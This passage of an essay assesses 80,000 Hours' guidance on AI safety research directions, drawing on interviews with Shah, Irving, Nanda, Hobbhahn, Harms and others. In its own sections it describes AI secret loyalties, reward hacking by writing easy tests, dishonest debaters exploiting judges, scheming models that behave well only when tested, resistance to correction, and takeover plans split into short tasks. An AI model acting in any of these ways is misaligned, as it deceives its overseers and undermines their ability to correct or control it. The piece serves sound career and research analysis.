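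One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AI work under another name and keep the original organisation as a guide to many causes. They argued that new projects could not quickly replace its reputation, and that the world would still need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics even if transformative AI were five years away. A staff member replied that a separate website remained possible, but that the main question was how to use the people and website the organisation already had.

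The part of the plan most relevant to choosing a technical direction was a promise to develop deeper views on the biggest AI risks and how to reduce them. Such views could have helped 80,000 Hours compare the directions, but by August 2026 it had not added a comparison to the career review.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of its list of world problems (*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*). It was unsure how likely they were, but thought that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover because so few people were doing so. One danger is a "secret loyalty", where an AI system appears to serve the public but its makers have trained it to advance their own interests. Detecting secret loyalties would be partly a technical problem, and people who work on interpretability, evaluations or model organisms already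 have many of the relevant skills. 80,000 Hours does not mention this problem in its list of research directions, so a newcomer who reads only the career review would miss it.

Benjamin Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out in May 2026. 80,000 Hours describes it as a completely revised edition of its career guide, with a large new section on AI. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) about the book, Todd said that people too easily assume AI safety needs only technical researchers. He still thought misalignment and loss of control were probably the most important and neglected risks, and he still wanted more technical researchers, but he also saw great demand for people in operations, communications and government.

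Todd describes three scenarios for AI progress, which range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He doesn't think everyone has to plan for the fastest one. A senior government official has a lot of influence now and should probably use it soon, whereas a new graduate may have much more to contribute in ten years. People should therefore consider both how urgent the risks are and when they could do the most about them.

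The same reasoning can help with choosing a research direction, although 80,000 Hours has not applied it that way. Control and evaluations can be useful for models that companies are about to release, so an experienced engineer who expects AGI by 2029 has a strong reason to work on them. Theoretical research may need many years to produce anything a developer could use, so it is a better choice in the longer scenarios. A student with an exceptional talent for theory could reasonably bet on one of the longer scenarios, since they would have little time to contribute in the shortest one.

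Todd also told Qureshi that METR had about 30 potentially high-value projects but enough staff for only one or two each quarter. At that rate, finishing them would take roughly four to eight years. He used this as an argument for donations, but it is also rare evidence about demand within a single research direction. It suggests that evaluations has room for additional capable researchers, if METR and similar groups have the money and managers to take them on.

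## Which directions do podcast guests and critics find promising?

80,000 Hours doesn't compare research directions in its career review, but guests on its podcast often do. 80,000 Hours has not adopted their opinions as its own. In two of the most detailed interviews, both released in 2026, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving point newcomers towards quite different work.

### Shah's case for work that companies can use

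Shah leads the AGI safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind and was one of the three people who commented on the career review. 80,000 Hours published his latest interview in June 2026 but recorded it some months earlier, soon after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. He stressed that he was speaking for himself.

Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to deserve a lot of work, but he has seen no convincing argument that it will happen by default. He accepts that developers could easily reward deception by accident. But companies train models by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on tasks that last perhaps a week, or a month at most, so he expects a badly trained model to learn to cheat for a high score within that period. Taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Shah can't rule out that short-term cheating would grow into such a goal,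 but he doesn't think people should expect it. In Wiblin and Harris's *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), he similarly thought nobody had compelling arguments that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe.

He also expects AI to improve fairly smoothly as companies add computing power and researchers, which should let people see many problems coming. His team usually plans for problems it expects within the next three months to five years. It doesn't try to solve every problem of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in advance, because Shah thinks nobody can yet list them all.

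One of Google DeepMind's papers gives an example of this practical work. A model that writes both a program and its tests can cheat by writing easy tests and then poor code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the easy tests because they lead to a reward later. The researchers instead rewarded each step separately, according to how useful an overseer expected it to be. The model then gained nothing by setting up the cheat, even if the overseer would never have spotted it. But an overseer may also mark down a brilliant step that they don't understand.

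Shah advises outsiders who want a company to use their research soon to ask someone there whether it would be useful before they start, and then to produce either a solution or a way of measuring a problem. Datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are relatively easy to adopt. A new method should be as simple as possible. Its inventor should check how much computing power and delay it adds, and compare it with a well-tuned version of the obvious alternative. He thinks research that only improves understanding is worth doing, but companies are unlikely to use it directly.

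Redwood Research's work on control has probably helped Shah's team more than any other outside research. It gave the team a way to compare the safety and usefulness of different arrangements for supervising a model that nobody fully trusts. Shah expects that in the medium term Google DeepMind will rely mainly on control to argue that misalignment won't make Gemini dangerous inside the company. His team had also come to need more software engineers who would put obvious safeguards in place, and fewer people who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it.

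### Irving's case for neglected bets

Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on aligning superintelligence. Tom Reed interviewed him for 80,000 Hours on 29 June 2026. Irving thinks the leading companies all have roughly the same plan, which is to train models to have good character, get them to help supervise stronger models, and monitor them closely. He says this could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that it will.

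He worries most about the point at which models overtake the people supervising them and illustrates this with the board game Go. A model that trains only against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and then loses badly to a strong player. A model that trains on human judgements could likewise learn to exploit mistakes that people can't see.

Researchers have already found a version of this problem in debate, one of the main methods of scalable oversight. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran experiments in which people argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, complicated argument whose flaw neither side could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere, which sounded unconvincing. Irving knows of no good solution and expects other forms of scalable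 oversight to have a similar weakness.

Resolution is therefore working on learning theory, complexity theory, scalable oversight, agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason), philosophy, and personas (clusters of traits that models pick up from human writing). Irving doesn't need all of these lines of research to succeed. One useful result would be a simplified mathematical model in which one training method works and another fails, because companies would then know which to try at full scale.

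Irving says the companies do hardly any theory because experiments have worked so well for them. He also expects AI to speed up theory more than experiments, since a computer can check whether a proof is correct. AI's progress in mathematics since the interview supports this prediction. But a proof helps only if its assumptions resemble how companies train models, and Irving expects finding the right definitions to remain the creative part of the job.

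### Where do they disagree?

Although Shah and Irving reach different conclusions, neither is much reassured by the good behaviour of current models, because overseeing them is still much easier than overseeing superhuman ones would be. Both also expect monitoring to help.

Irving and Shah disagree sharply about what training on short tasks implies. Irving thinks Shah confuses the length of a plan with the length of the tasks in it, and calls Shah's argument "completely wrong". A plan to take over the world might take years, but a model could write it in a week and carry it out in pieces that each take less than a week.

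This is a good reply to anyone who thinks short training would leave a model unable to carry out a long plan, but Shah's argument is mainly about the goals the model would have. About those goals, Irving says only that he sees no natural cutoff, since there is no obvious reason for a model that cheats in small ways to become good once it can cheat in large ones. Neither has shown which goals this kind of training produces. Researchers could investigate this by training models to cheat on short tasks and then testing how they behave on much longer ones.

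The two also disagree about whether developers will be able to correct their mistakes. Shah expects developers to notice problems early and fix them, and thinks AI that speeds up ordinary AI research will speed up safety research too. Irving points out that a mistake in making a model more capable produces a weak model, which the company notices and improves, while a mistake in aligning a superintelligent model could end with the model taking over. If each kind of mistake happened in 20% of new models, the company would recover from the first kind but perhaps never from the second.

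Their timelines also differ. Shah thought AI might need about a decade to match human AI researchers, while Irving's most likely scenario is superintelligence within two to three years, though he accepts it could take 10 or 20. Shah's estimate now looks long compared with the November forecasts of Lifland and colleagues, who expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027. But short timelines also leave less time for theory to produce anything useful, so they don't clearly favour Irving's agenda. Irving replies that so few people have tried that there may still be easy discoveries to make, especially with AI doing much of the work.

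For a newcomer, Shah's premises favour engineering work on control, monitoring and evaluations, preferably at a company. He thinks company safety teams are probably the biggest force for making AI technically safe. Irving's premises favour theory for people with exceptional mathematical ability, and he thinks many safety researchers at companies should move to governments or nonprofits, where one more person would make more difference. Both men had jobs to fill, which is a reason to be a little sceptical of their advice on where to work.

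Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives some support to Irving's point about crowding. It estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on improving models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs, mostly in company teams that refine models after initial training. It also lists the approach's assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth and that models can't easily deceive people without practice, and anyone who doubts these has a reason to choose another agenda.

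A newcomer who can't settle the dispute could choose control or scalable oversight. Control is useful if Shah is right and could catch some failures if Irving is right. Irving includes scalable oversight among his best bets, and Shah was optimistic about it in 2023. Theory is a riskier choice because its value depends much more on Irving's premises.

### Which evaluations are worth building?

Barnes now leads METR, and 80,000 Hours interviewed her in 2025 about its best-known measurement. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, and found that this length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow roughly elevenfold in two years. The measurement matters for safety because it helps estimate how soon models might be able to carry out dangerous projects on their own.

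Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. He presents the work as a race to solve scheming before models become superhuman. A model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, so evaluations need people who can design realistic situations and interpret ambiguous behaviour, as well as people who can write the code.

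Shah supports evaluations but thinks the field puts too much weight on testing models just before public release. Companies are in a hurry then, so they have an incentive to make the tests quick. Because capabilities grow fairly smoothly, he would rather test earlier models and leave a safety margin. A misaligned model could also do more damage inside the company, where it has more access, than after release. He makes an exception for tests of how a model tends to behave, since a small change in training can alter that a lot.

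Shah would prefer outside auditors who know a company well and can examine its tests in detail. If he had to change career, one of his top two choices would be work on safety scorecards such as AI Lab Watch, which compares companies' practices. For someone drawn to evaluations, he thinks auditing companies or testing the models that companies use internally is more promising than building another test to run at a model's launch.

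### How did interpretability's promise change?

Interpretability is the clearest case of a leading researcher changing his mind about the promise of a direction 80,000 Hours lists. 80,000 Hours cites a long list of ways interpretability could reduce risk, written by Neel Nanda, who now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that most such justifications were weak and that researchers could often reach the same goals more easily without interpretability.

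By July 2025, according to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Nanda had also given up his early hope of completely reverse-engineering AI models. He now thought that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would still be a great help if other techniques filled the gaps. When introducing Nanda, Wiblin mentioned the risk that people would treat interpretability as a "silver bullet".

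His team changed its work accordingly. It had already given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, after they did poorly on practical tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team no longer aimed for complete understanding. It would still study the insides of models, but would judge its methods on tasks connected to specific safety goals. He drew on Anthropic's research into whether its Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested, in which a simple method of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex ones.

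Other researchers were still studying models' mechanisms in detail in 2025. Arb Research lists work from that year in which Anthropic's researchers traced circuits inside language models, and open-source tools for doing the same.

Nanda's change of view supports Segerie's doubts about the most ambitious hopes for interpretability, but the Claude Sonnet result is evidence against dismissing the field, because a simple method of working inside the model was effective there. Newcomers who want to test practical tools would be doing the kind of work that Nanda's team now puts first, while those who want to explain a network completely would have to look for mentors elsewhere, although the team's shift may have made that goal more neglected.

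80,000 Hours has not revised its entry on interpretability to reflect this, though further down the page it recommends the interview with Nanda. A student who started a five-year PhD on complete explanations in 2023 would still have been working on it when Google DeepMind's team gave up that goal. Nanda's career advice suits a field whose goals can change this quickly. In his second interview with Wiblin, he called it "completely false" that people need to finish a PhD, and advised them to leave if a better opportunity comes along.

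### An objection to giving AI good values

80,000 Hours' *why teaching AI right from wrong could get everyone killed* (2026) describes the view of Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the only safe design is an AI with no values of its own. This contradicts an assumption behind much mainstream alignment work. Such an AI would defer entirely to its operators and let them modify it or shut it down, a property researchers call corrigibility.

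Others usually want an AI to be corrigible while it also pursues a good goal. Harms thinks the goal would give the AI a reason to resist correction, and that even a goal people agree with would become distorted as the AI improved itself. He is especially worried because, as he told 80,000 Hours, engineers can learn from a crashed aeroplane, but nobody could start again after a superintelligence had killed everyone.

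According to Wiblin, almost no experiments have followed from Harms's theory, and Harms is looking for collaborators. A capable engineer could contribute early, perhaps by building the first test of whether training for corrigibility alone works better than combining it with other goals. But the idea may be neglected partly because other researchers don't believe in it. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubts that it would help at all. An obedient AI would also do nothing to stop its operators from misusing it. A short experiment would be a sensible start, since it could show whether the idea deserves several years of someone's career.

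### How well can anyone judge promise?

Specialists' opinions can reverse within a few years. Shah told 80,000 Hours that people once liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training text, because a model that understood the subject could help with it. Two or three years later, opinion favoured filtering that research out, because a model might learn from it to imitate a malicious AI or, if misaligned, to evade the safeguards.

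Companies' priorities change too. Google DeepMind didn't try to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, while it considered its models too weak for serious misuse. Stronger models have since made misuse a concern, and Shah says the company would now definitely use research on defences. Anyone who judged this research by the company's interest a year or two earlier would have underrated it.

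Whole agendas are especially hard to judge because each contains many projects and may take years to produce results. Shah and Irving, who both have long experience, still disagree about premises that would change any ranking of agendas.

Newcomers can at least look up those premises. For many agendas, Arb Research briefly explains how the work is supposed to help and links to critics. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the agendas, so their summaries are more useful for finding the arguments than for judging whether they are right.

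### Does the choice of guests amount to a ranking?

A critic could say that 80,000 Hours does rank research directions, through the podcast guests it invites. The career review recommends twelve interviews from 2025 and 2026, which divide roughly as follows.

| Main subject | Guests |
|---|---|
| Evaluations and model organisms | Beth Barnes, Marius Hobbhahn, Owain Evans |
| Control and the risk of AI takeover | Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt |
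| New designs for safe AI | Yoshua Bengio, Max Harms |
| Strategy and governance | Ajeya Cotra, Allan Dafoe |
| Several technical directions | Rohin Shah, Geoffrey Irving |
| Interpretability | Neel Nanda |

None of the twelve episodes is mainly about robustness or preventing misuse. Cooperative AI has no episode of its own either, although Dafoe led the paper that 80,000 Hours cites for it. Control has two guests from the same nonprofit, Redwood Research. The hosts aren't neutral. While interviewing Shah, Wiblin urged listeners to go back to the Shlegeris episode and called control "very important foundational work". Reed's summary of the Irving interview includes an advertisement for jobs at Resolution.

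The objection is partly right, because listeners will hear much better arguments for some directions than for others. But the count is a poor guide to how promising 80,000 Hours thinks each direction is. Inviting two different guests would change the order, and hosts also choose guests who have something new to say or explain things well. The guests also contradict one another, which would be less likely if 80,000 Hours were only inviting people who work on its favourite directions. 80,000 Hours could answer much of the criticism by explaining how it chooses guests and by inviting strong advocates of the missing directions. Until it does, someone considering robustness will have to look elsewhere for the best case for it.
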